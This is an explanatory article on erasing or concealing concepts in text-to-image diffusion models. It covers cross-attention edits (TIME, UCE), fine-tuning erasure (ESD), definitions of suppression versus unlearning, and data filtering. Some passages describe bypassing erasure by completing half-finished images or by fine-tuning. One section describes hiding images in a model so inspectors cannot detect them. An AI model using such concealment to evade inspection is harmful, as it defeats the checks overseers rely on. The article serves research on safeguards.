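# Editing the weights of diffusion models to conceal unwanted capabilities

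## How a text prompt steers a diffusion model, and what a weight edit changes

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train it on large collections of captioned images from the web, and it can learn to generate things they don't want, such as close imitations of a living painter's work. One remedy is to change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behavior. Some methods do this through a closed-form edit, which uses a formula to calculate new values for a few of the weight matrices, with no further training. The target concept is the object, style, person or kind of content that the developer wants to stop the model from generating. The base model is the model before the edit, and the edited model is the version the developer releases afterwards.

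Most experiments on such edits use Stable Diffusion, whose weights were released in 2022 by CompVis, a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. The model is now old, but *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still tested on version 1.4 alongside a newer generator.

### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion consists of an image autoencoder, a denoising network and a text encoder (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The autoencoder saves computation by compressing a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, about a forty-eighth of the original data. Its decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed running the whole generative process on this smaller grid,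 called the latent, and decoding only at the end.

To train the denoising network, the developer takes a captioned image, compresses it, and mixes in a known quantity of random noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the average squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

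Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at noise level $t$, $c$ is the encoded caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler, the program that drives the process, starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats. The evaluations in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* used 50 such steps. The example code for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a current open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, also sets 50, with a comment that 28 can be a good trade-off. FLUX.2 is a flow-matching model, a newer type that predicts a direction from noise towards an image instead of predicting the noise. As Zheng and colleagues point out, both types start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update.

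For versions 1.3 and 1.4, CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples, so the same network can also denoise without a prompt. Classifier-free guidance, introduced by Ho and Salimans (2022) in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, uses this ability. At each step, the sampler makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then extrapolates from the unprompted prediction past the prompted one: $\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$. A larger $w$ makes the image match the prompt more closely and, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, reduces the variety of the results.

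### How the words reach the picture

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the token in its context. In "a pack of blue roses", for example, the embedding for "roses" also contains some information about "blue". Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and CompVis kept this encoder fixed while training Stable Diffusion.

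These embeddings enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, 16 of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each layer has three learned matrices. $W_Q$ acts on features of the current noisy image and produces a query for every position in it. $W_K$ turns each token's embedding into a key, which the layer compares with the queries. $W_V$ turns the same embedding into a value, the content that the token can contribute. For a token with embedding $c_i$ and image features $\varphi(z_t)$:

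$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad k_i=W_K\,c_i,\qquad v_i=W_V\,c_i$$

Stacking the keys into a matrix $K$ and the values into $V$, the layer computes

$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right),\qquad O=MV$$

where $m$ is the length of a key. The softmax converts each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one. So $M$, the attention map, holds a weight for every pairing of a position with a token, and the output $O$ is the matching weighted average of the values.

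If the prompt is "a vase of roses", the queries at positions where petals are forming match the key for "roses", so those positions receive mostly the value for "roses". Roughly, keys determine where a word takes effect, and values determine what it contributes there. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) supports the claim about keys. In its experiments, copying the attention maps from one generation into a second with an altered prompt preserved the first picture's layout while the content changed.

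$W_Q$ works on the image, which is different at every step. $W_K$ and $W_V$ work on text alone. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built an editing method, TIME, on exactly this. For a given prompt, the key and value of "roses" in a given layer are the same at the first step and the fiftieth, whatever the picture looks like by then. Now replace $W_V$ with a matrix $W_V'$ chosen so that

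$$W_V'\,c_{\text{roses}}\approx W_V\,c_{\text{blue roses}}$$

and do the same for $W_K$. From then on a prompt for roses produces the keys and values of blue roses, at every step and for every starting noise, though the user has typed nothing about blue. To suppress a target concept, the developer puts a harmless substitute in the place of the blue roses. That substitute is the anchor concept: "art", say, for a painter's name.

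Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so a developer can solve for the new matrix with algebra, without generating trial images. Specifying the matrix's output for one embedding fixes its effect along only one direction in a 768-dimensional space, which leaves a good deal of freedom to keep its effect on other words nearly unchanged.

TIME alters $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all 16 layers, 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters, in about 0.4 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Orgad and colleagues tested it on 104 edits and used CLIP to classify each picture as showing the old attribute or the new one. For the edited prompts, the share of pictures with the new attribute rose from 10.5% to 88.1%. But related words have overlapping embeddings, so an edit can also change pictures it should leave alone. An edit that makes dogs green, for example, should also make puppies green but not cats.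 On related prompts that should not have changed, the share of pictures that kept the old attribute fell from 90.1% to 68.3%.

The rest of the network is unchanged and still holds plenty of information about the target concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, in which positions in the image exchange information with one another, contributed car features either way. An edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore changes how a word affects the image, but not the layers that give a car its shape once something other than that word has started to produce one.

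### Where unintended capabilities come from

An unintended capability is something a model can generate that its developer neither intended nor wants. Such capabilities are almost inevitable because the training objective scores noise predictions the same way on every captioned image, whether or not anyone wants the model to learn from it. If enough captions contain a painter's name, training favours learning that painter's style and linking it to the name, because doing so lowers the error.

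Stable Diffusion's training data come from a collection too large to inspect by hand. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the collection, which contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English, and was filtered automatically with CLIP. In the model card, CompVis warn that the collection includes adult content and is unsuitable for use in products without further safeguards.

During training, diffusion models learn to mimic more than 1,800 artistic styles, according to a count cited in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023). In the user study for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, 13 participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. The artists' own pictures averaged 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for genuine work by similar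 human artists. With so few participants, the gap between the last two figures is probably not meaningful, but a painter might still object to a model that matches their style as closely as similar human artists do.

A developer could remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model. CompVis estimated that the original training took 150,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot of computation to remove one painter's style, and retraining may not fully remove the capability. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its training data, but when Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through it, a detector still found 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

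### Why developers want the change inside the weights

Filtering the output takes much less computation than retraining. Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, an image classifier with CLIP as its parent model, according to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. If the filter detects unsafe content in a finished image, it returns a black image instead. The denoising network does not depend on the filter, which has its own folder in the file listing of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, so a user who runs the model at home can leave it out.

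Prompt filters have the same weakness, as do methods that steer the sampler away from unsafe content during generation. All of these run in code outside the weights. Zheng and colleagues accept that these safeguards can reduce unsafe output on a hosted service, where users can't access that code, but once the weights are public, an attacker can run the model without it.

Black Forest Labs uses both kinds of protection. The FLUX.2 [dev] repository includes filters for prompts and outputs, and the licence requires users to run them or review images by hand. The company may check known deployers at random, but nothing in the software enforces the requirement. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that the company also suppresses certain concepts in the model itself because other people can deploy an open-weight model without the developer's oversight, and because the developer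 cannot withdraw every copy if a flaw turns up after release. The company used several rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task) and reports 77 to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than in earlier checkpoints.

### Closed-form edits and erasure by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the older and more familiar way to put a suppression into the weights. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, is the standard example. It needs no pictures of the target concept, because the base model supplies its own. The procedure keeps two copies of the denoising network, one frozen and one in training. The copy in training partly denoises an image under a prompt $c$ that names the target. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that half-finished image twice, with the prompt and without it, and the two predictions together give the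 training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the frozen copy of the model, $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the model's prediction. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this difference, while ESD trains the network to subtract it. After 1,000 small updates, a prompt for the target steers the edited model away from it.

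The effect of an edit depends on which weights the developer trains. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase Van Gogh's style, it disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles barely changed. ESD-u also removed elements of Van Gogh's style from many other artists' styles. This is consistent with the car pictures, because visual features outside cross-attention are not tied to a particular word.

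Ten models were each trained with ESD-u to erase one class of object, and an independent image classifier checked the results. On average, the share of pictures that the classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied by class. Recognition of French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because in some cases the training had removed the crosses and left the building.

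A closed-form edit involves no such loop. The developer specifies the keys and values the target concept should have, and a least-squares formula returns the matrices that come closest to producing them while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, takes less than a minute. Kim and Qi consider speed the main advantage. They also cite the lack of overfitting risk during training and the reduced tuning of settings, though TIME still requires choosing a strength setting.

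The closed-form formula is fast, but it directly controls only the keys and values inside each layer, and the picture emerges after dozens of passes through the entire network. Zheng and colleagues object that closed-form methods never check the edited model on the half-finished images it produces during sampling, so it can drift from the intended behaviour and leave the erasure incomplete. ESD does train on images from the edited copy. However, the 2023 paper that introduced it was too confident in claiming that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Kim and Qi's survey, published two years later, devotes a section to attacks that bypass erasure.

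A user with the weights can also train the edited model further, commonly by one of three methods. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights by training on new images. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one subject so that including a chosen token in the prompt makes the model generate that subject.

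Zheng and colleagues do not try to defend against any such training, reasoning that it can in principle bring back an erased concept. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power an attacker would need, but its evaluation did not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs.

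## What it means to conceal, suppress or unlearn a capability

A developer's claim that a model no longer paints like Van Gogh could mean that a few dozen prompts containing his name no longer produce images in his style, or that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on his paintings. Researchers use "erasure" and "unlearning" for results anywhere between these two, so it helps to sort the claims by what would disprove them.

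| Claim about the edited model | A result that would disprove it |
|---|---|
| It generates no pictures of the target concept for a listed set of prompts | "A village by Van Gogh" is on the list and still gives a Van Gogh |
| None for any prompt | A misspelt name, or a description of his brushwork, gives one |
| None for any input or sampling procedure | The model turns a half-finished Van Gogh into a finished one |
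| None after modest fine-tuning | Brief training on a few of his paintings brings the style back |
| The same behaviour as a model trained without the concept | The two models respond to "Van Gogh" in different ways |

Each of the first four claims implies the one before it, because "any prompt" includes the listed prompts, a prompt is one kind of input, and fine-tuning for zero steps leaves the edited model unchanged. The comparison with a retrained model doesn't imply the others, although researchers usually treat it as the most demanding claim. It requires the edited model to match the retrained one, so if the retrained model draws the target concept, the edited model should too.

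A concept is concealed when ordinary prompts no longer produce it but the model can still generate it. Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) use "concealment" in *Unlearning or Concealment?* for methods that break the link between a concept and its prompts but leave the concept in the model. The last row of the table describes the claim of unlearning in the strict sense.

### Suppression for a list of prompts

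Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, give the weakest claim a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ be the set of all images that show the target concept, and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ the list of prompts that the developer wants to neutralise. Conditional suppression means that

$$p_\theta(x\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}\mid c)=0\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$$

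where $\theta$ stands for the edited weights and $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the distribution of images that the model generates from prompt $c$. The condition places no limit on prompts outside the list, on other ways of starting or running the sampler, or on what happens once someone changes $\theta$.

Conditional suppression implies none of the stronger claims. In an extreme case, a developer could add one rule to the base model that generates a picture for "a landscape" whenever the prompt exactly matches an entry on the list. The resulting model satisfies the formula, but a listed prompt with one extra comma still produces a Van Gogh, and so does an unlisted prompt paired with a half-finished Van Gogh. Fine-tuning has nothing to restore because the weights are unchanged, and on every unlisted prompt the model behaves like one trained on his paintings.

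A closed-form edit does better than this rule, because it acts on embeddings, and prompts with similar embeddings change together. The developer has to measure how far the effect spreads beyond the list.

The zero in the formula is also an idealisation, because no finite number of pictures can establish that the rate is exactly zero. If a tester generates $n$ pictures from the listed prompts and none shows the target, the true rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For three thousand pictures, this bound is about one in a thousand, and it applies only to those prompts and that sampler.

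### The retraining standard

Suppose the developer could go back and train the model again without the target concept. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, call the result a retain-only model and use it to define success. They split the training data into $\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}$, the examples to remove, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, everything else. If $f_{\text{retain}}$ is a model trained from scratch on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ alone, then the edited model $f_{\text{unlearn}}$ has unlearned the concept when

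$$f_{\text{unlearn}}(x)\approx f_{\text{retain}}(x)\quad\text{for every input } x$$

This standard is appealing because it distinguishes a model that lacks a concept from one that merely avoids it, and the two can produce quite different pictures. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures in 50 artistic styles to make a base model, then fine-tuned other copies on the same collection without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. When prompted for a Van Gogh, these retain-only models produced pictures in a wrong but consistent style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. Copies trained from different random seeds did much the same. ESD and a second fine-tuning method, EDiff, instead made the base model produce pictures in no particular style when prompted with his name.

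By the usual measure both methods had succeeded, since a style classifier failed to recognise Van Gogh in 98 to 100% of the pictures. Cho and colleagues also measured the distance between each edited model and a retain-only one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{retain}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{retain}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{unlearned}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{retain}}(x\mid c)}\right]$$

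The first term is large if the edited model assigns low probability to the retain-only model's pictures, and the second is large if the retain-only model assigns low probability to the edited model's pictures. For Van Gogh, two retain-only models trained from different seeds were 1.9 apart. The base model's distance from a retain-only model was 108 before unlearning, 209 after ESD and 328 after EDiff. All four methods tested increased the distance for all three painters. A bland picture in response to a painter's name can even reveal the edit, because a model that had never seen the painter's work would have attempted some style.

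These distances are rough, since Cho and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities from denoising errors. A bigger problem is that their retain-only models were copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original training had already included Van Gogh. Only the fine-tuning data left out his pictures, so the blue and the waves may come from the original training. The experiment didn't include a closed-form edit, but an edit that replaces "Van Gogh" with "art" aims at the same neutral picture, so it would probably do badly for the same reason.

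Applying the standard directly is expensive because it means retraining the model. Each new removal request would also require another full training run. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026), a paper on faster image generators, still gives the expense of retraining as the reason for editing existing models.

Even with unlimited computing power, the developer would have to decide which images count as examples of the concept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman to show why this is hard. Removing every copyrighted image of him would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything related to him could mean discarding comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. Different choices give different retrained models, so there is no single reference model to judge an edit against.

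A retrained model may also reconstruct the concept from the remaining data. CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, learned only from images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. When Bogen and colleagues gave it the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it produced a picture that resembled him. The model meets the retraining standard, at least for the copyrighted images. But it fails even the weakest claim in the table, because a prompt that any developer would put on the list still produces the target.

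Photographs of Mickey Mouse merchandise and costumes are still pictures of Mickey Mouse, so this example is partly about where to draw the boundary of a concept. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives cleaner evidence that diffusion models combine parts. In experiments with simple shapes of different colours and sizes, models learned to generate combinations missing from their training data, provided the data contained enough examples of the parts. A model trained without pictures of chain saws might still generate one if it has seen chains, motors and orange plastic handles.

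The standard that matters therefore depends on the complaint. If a painter objects that her work was used in training without her consent, suppressing the output doesn't address her complaint. Even retraining the model without her work may not be enough if she objects to imitations. Courts have sometimes accepted suppression without deletion. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's top court required Google to hide certain links from searchers in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

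George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, accept the retain-only model as the ideal and propose a substitute that doesn't require training one. They give each image a score $E(x)\ge 0$ for how strongly it shows the target concept, and set a limit on the average score across prompts. Of all the distributions that respect the limit, they choose the one closest to the base model's:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(c)}$$

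Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(c)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose that for "a village at night" the base model produces 50% photographs, 30% cartoons and 20% Van Goghs. A heavy penalty on the Van Goghs alone almost eliminates them, and the rest becomes 62.5% photographs and 37.5% cartoons, the same five-to-three ratio as before. Conditional suppression doesn't require the other outputs to keep their proportions, so a model that answered every listed prompt with a grey square would satisfy it.

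The formula is weakest for the prompt "Van Gogh" itself. Almost every image the base model generates for it is penalised, so the formula favours the few that escape the penalty, and these may not resemble what a retain-only model would generate. The limit also applies to an average, so a few rare prompts could still produce the style. In practice, George and colleagues compute the score from CLIP's similarity ratings, with no penalty below a threshold, so the target distribution reproduces CLIP's mistakes about what a Van Gogh looks like.

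### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid a second training run by filtering the data before training the model. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. The new version made it harder to generate explicit images and images of celebrities, and many users were unhappy about the change (Fortune, 2022).

The test by Gandikota and colleagues showed that the filter was incomplete. In the model card for version 2.1, Stability AI described the filtering only as a way to "partially mitigate" the adult content in the training data. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, told critics that users could fine-tune the model on explicit images if they wanted it to generate them, according to The Decoder.

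Users also noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular phrase in prompts for earlier versions, no longer had its usual effect. Some suspected Stability AI of removing artists from the data, but The Decoder reported that the company had not singled out artists for removal. The more likely cause is version 2.0's new text encoder, trained by LAION. If the new encoder gave an artist's name a less distinctive embedding, the denoising network could have learned from the paintings without strongly linking them to the name. The ability to imitate the artist would then have been concealed by accident, which users mistook for deletion.

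A filter may not have to catch every example of an unwanted concept. In its experiments with coloured shapes, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* varied the number of training examples of one combination from 0 to 300. The model first memorised examples, and its ability to generalise then grew more than proportionally with their number. On this basis, the paper suggests that keeping a concept below a critical frequency could be enough to stop a model from learning it. An experiment with simple shapes can't establish the threshold for a web-scale model, but the result is a reason to filter even when some examples will slip through.

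More recently, developers have used filtering and editing together. Before training FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs removed several categories of explicit material and, with the Internet Watch Foundation, known illegal images. The company wanted to prevent users from bringing out harmful features learned from the data or combining lawful features into an unlawful picture. It evidently didn't expect filtering alone to achieve this, because it later fine-tuned the model to suppress concepts. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* describes a cycle in which outside testers attacked the model, the company fine-tuned it again in response, and the testers then evaluated the version proposed for release. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), revised in June, still lists filtering for harmful and illegal content.

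The outside firm, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 family and its competitors with about 3,800 prompts. Some disguised the request, and others tried to assemble a forbidden image from permitted parts. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. Because the sample of hostile prompts was broad, this is evidence of more than conditional suppression on a fixed list, but a low failure rate does not meet the standard of "none for any prompt".

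Filtering the training data has one clear advantage over editing because it leaves no earlier version of the weights with the capability intact. But the developer has to know before training what to exclude. With editing, the developer can respond to a painter who complains a year after release, and needs little more than her name to do so.

### Avoidance and removal

Two edited models can produce the same harmless picture for "Van Gogh" for different reasons. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish guidance-based avoidance, in which the edit steers the prompt towards something else, from destruction-based removal, in which the target concept itself becomes unlikely whatever the guidance. They point out that a coherent picture of something else is weak evidence for either mechanism, because diffusion models also produce coherent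 pictures for random strings such as "asdf hjasfk".

Lu and colleagues describe the distinction in words, but Bayes' rule gives a rough way to write it down. The probability of an image given a prompt is proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)$$

Up to a scaling factor, the left side corresponds to the network's noise prediction with the prompt, and the first term on the right to its prediction without one. The last term is the difference between the two. Avoidance changes this last term, so the words "Van Gogh" no longer steer the image towards his style, but it leaves $p(x)$ unchanged for his paintings, whereas removal lowers it.

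A closed-form edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$ is avoidance by design, since those matrices only process text. It can plausibly suppress the capability for the listed prompts and many related ones, but there is no particular reason to expect this for inputs that don't depend on its name.

Removal and avoidance should also differ in the substitutes they produce. After removal, the prompt may still guide the model towards Van Gogh, so the model should fairly consistently produce the nearest style that remains likely. If the edit has disrupted the guidance, the substitutes should vary more. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can produce consistent substitutes too, which seems especially likely for a closed-form edit with a fixed anchor concept. A consistent substitute is therefore weak evidence of removal.

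Removal has its own drawback, because paintings that resemble Van Gogh's are likely to lose probability along with his. It also differs from unlearning, which aims to match a model trained without Van Gogh. Such a model would not specifically avoid pictures like his, and given most of one of his canvases, it might well extend the brushstrokes into an empty corner. An edited model that could not do this would have lost more than the retraining standard requires.

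### Where the definitions give different answers

Lu and colleagues had the base model start generating an image in Van Gogh's style, stopped it after 5 of 50 steps, and passed the unfinished image to a model from which UCE had erased that style. The edited model completed the image in Van Gogh's style, as we would expect if the edit had produced avoidance. Such a model can satisfy conditional suppression, and perhaps even suppression for any prompt, but it fails when the input includes an unfinished image.

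The image is still mostly noise after the base model's five steps, so the edited model must have supplied most of the brushwork. If the base model had run 45 steps, the result would be much weaker evidence that the edited model can produce the style, because almost any denoising network can tidy up a nearly finished picture. Giving a retain-only model the same unfinished image would show how much of the style comes from the starting point.

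A model whose training data contained no chain saws, and which can't assemble one from parts, could still learn to draw them if a user fine-tuned it with DreamBooth on five photographs of a chain saw. Before the fine-tuning, this model would meet the retraining standard by definition and generate no chain saws for any input, but it would not satisfy the claim about fine-tuning.

This is awkward for Liu and Zhang's test of genuine removal, which counts a concept as still present if a small change to the weights, together with a changed prompt, gives the model a nonzero probability of producing images of it. Read literally, the test would imply that the model had the concept of a chain saw all along. Liu and Zhang recognise part of the difficulty, which they call the personalization–erasure paradox. The techniques that let people teach a model about their own dog can also restore what a developer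 has erased.

The claim about fine-tuning therefore needs a baseline and a stated budget, such as the number of pictures and training steps. Suppose the edited model draws good chain saws after 50 steps and a retain-only model needs 500. The difference suggests that the edited model had retained something. If both need 500, the experiment shows only that DreamBooth can teach the concept. The baseline must be measured on the same concept, because some concepts are harder to teach than others. In the experiments with coloured shapes, fine-tuning failed to teach a model certain new combinations, and it kept drawing small triangles instead.

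*Hiding Images in Diffusion Models by Editing Learned Score Functions* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder-to-detect edit that hides a picture in a diffusion model. In its scenario, a sender publishes the edited model, a recipient holds a secret key, and an inspector checks that published models behave normally. With the key, the recipient can recover the picture in a single denoising step, and people can't distinguish the result from the original. Without the key, the model generates ordinary images. The same method can hide four pictures for four recipients, each with a separate key.

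Chen and colleagues checked the ordinary images with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. For a model that makes small images, the distance was 4.79 before the edit and 4.77 after it. For larger images it rose from 7.46 to 8.39, so the edit had some side effects, but an inspector without the original model would have nothing to compare the 8.39 with.

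A hidden picture is an artificial case, because the sender planted one specific image and chose a key that is hard to guess, whereas a suppressed painting style is a general ability that users may stumble on in many ways. Still, it shows that an inspector can't prove from ordinary outputs that a model is unable to produce something. An inspector who generated a million normal pictures could show that the hidden one appears very rarely, if ever, in normal use, yet the recipient could still retrieve it on the first attempt.

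## Computing the edit to the cross-attention weights

To suppress Van Gogh's style, a developer needs to edit $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that they map his name to the anchor concept's keys and values and treat other words as before. The algebra is the same for both matrices, so $W_{\text{old}}$ is either matrix before the edit and $W$ is that matrix afterward. "Value" means the output of either matrix, even when the layer uses it as a key.

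### Moving one prompt onto another

Orgad and colleagues designed TIME to change a model's assumptions, but later erasure methods use the same algebra. The developer supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each token in the source with the same token in the destination. "Blue" has no matching token in the source, so TIME discards its embedding and relies on the information about "blue" in the destination's embedding for "roses".

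Let $c_i$ be the embedding of a source token, $c_i^*$ the embedding of its partner, and $v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}c_i^*$ the value that the partner produces in the base model. TIME finds the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

The sum measures how far the source tokens are from their new values. The term with $\lambda$ penalises any change to the matrix, by adding up the squared differences between its old and new entries. Both terms are quadratic in $W$, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

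$$\sum_i (Wc_i-v_i^*)\,c_i^\top+\lambda(W-W_{\text{old}})=0$$

Collecting everything that multiplies $W$ on one side gives the edited matrix, with $I$ for the identity matrix:

$$W=\Big(\lambda W_{\text{old}}+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

If the source has only one token, $c$, the effect on any other embedding $x$ is easy to read off:

$$Wx=W_{\text{old}}x+\frac{c^\top x}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}\,(v^*-W_{\text{old}}c)$$

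The edit shifts every value along the direction from the source's old value to its new one. The size of each shift depends on $c^\top x$, the overlap between the word's embedding and the source's. With a small $\lambda$, the source's value moves nearly the whole distance. If another word's embedding has the same length as the source's and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, that word's value moves about 0.6 of the distance, whether or not the developer wants it to.

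The green-dog edit changes puppies, as intended, but also cats, because both overlap with "dog". Only the size of that overlap separates them. Orgad and colleagues found that on related prompts that should have changed, such as those for puppies, the share of pictures with the new attribute rose from 12.3% to 69.0%.

Raising $\lambda$ weakens both effects, though $\lambda$ matters only once it is comparable to the squared length of the embeddings. Orgad and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100,000 on eight validation edits. Success on related prompts fell only from 67.8% to 62.5% as $\lambda$ went from 0.1 to 100, then dropped to 33.1% at 100,000. Over the whole range, the share of pictures that correctly stayed the same rose from 65.4% to 74.5%. Below 0.01, the calculation became numerically unstable. Editing $W_V$ alone, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, lowered success on related prompts to 59.8%,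 so editing the keys also helps.

The overlaps add up when a developer makes many edits. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 at once, the new attribute appeared in 89% of pictures for the edited prompts, but only 47% of the pictures that should have stayed the same did so. They had a similar problem when they used TIME to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of 35 professions. Editing "software developer" to produce more women also produced more female CEOs. No single penalty $\lambda$ suited every profession, and the best value ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks.

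### Adding concepts to preserve

TIME's penalty protects every direction in the embedding space equally, including directions that no prompt will ever use. With UCE, the developer can instead list the concepts that should stay as they are. Let $E$ be the set of target embeddings $c$, each with an anchor embedding $a$ and a new value $v^*=W_{\text{old}}a$, and let $P$ be the set of preserved embeddings $p$. Gandikota and colleagues minimise

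$$\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Wc-v^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{p\in P}\lVert Wp-W_{\text{old}}\,p\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum is the error on the targets, which should take the values of their anchors. The second is the error on the preserved concepts, which should keep their old values. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c\in E} v^*c^\top+W_{\text{old}}\sum_{p\in P} pp^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\in E} cc^\top+\sum_{p\in P} pp^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

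The left-hand factor stores the desired pairs of inputs and outputs. Each product $v^*c^\top$ is a matrix that turns $c$ into a multiple of $v^*$, and each $W_{\text{old}}\,pp^\top$ does the same for a preserved concept and its old value. The sum of these products would be enough if all the embeddings had length one and were at right angles to one another. But the embeddings of "Van Gogh" and "Monet" overlap, so the sum alone would return a mixture of their stored values for either name. The right-hand factor is the inverse of a matrix $N$ that records the lengths and overlaps of all the listed embeddings. Multiplying by $N^{-1}$ corrects for these as far as one matrix can.

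$N$ doesn't always have an inverse. It has 768 rows and columns, and each embedding raises its rank by at most one, so a developer who lists one target and fifty preserved painters leaves most directions undetermined. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by adding 768 artificial preserved concepts, one for each coordinate of the embedding space. Together their products form the identity matrix. Scaling it by $\lambda$ adds $\lambda I$ to $N$ and $\lambda W_{\text{old}}$ to the left-hand factor. For any nonzero $x$,

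$$x^\top(N+\lambda I)\,x=\sum_{c\in E}(c^\top x)^2+\sum_{p\in P}(p^\top x)^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2>0$$

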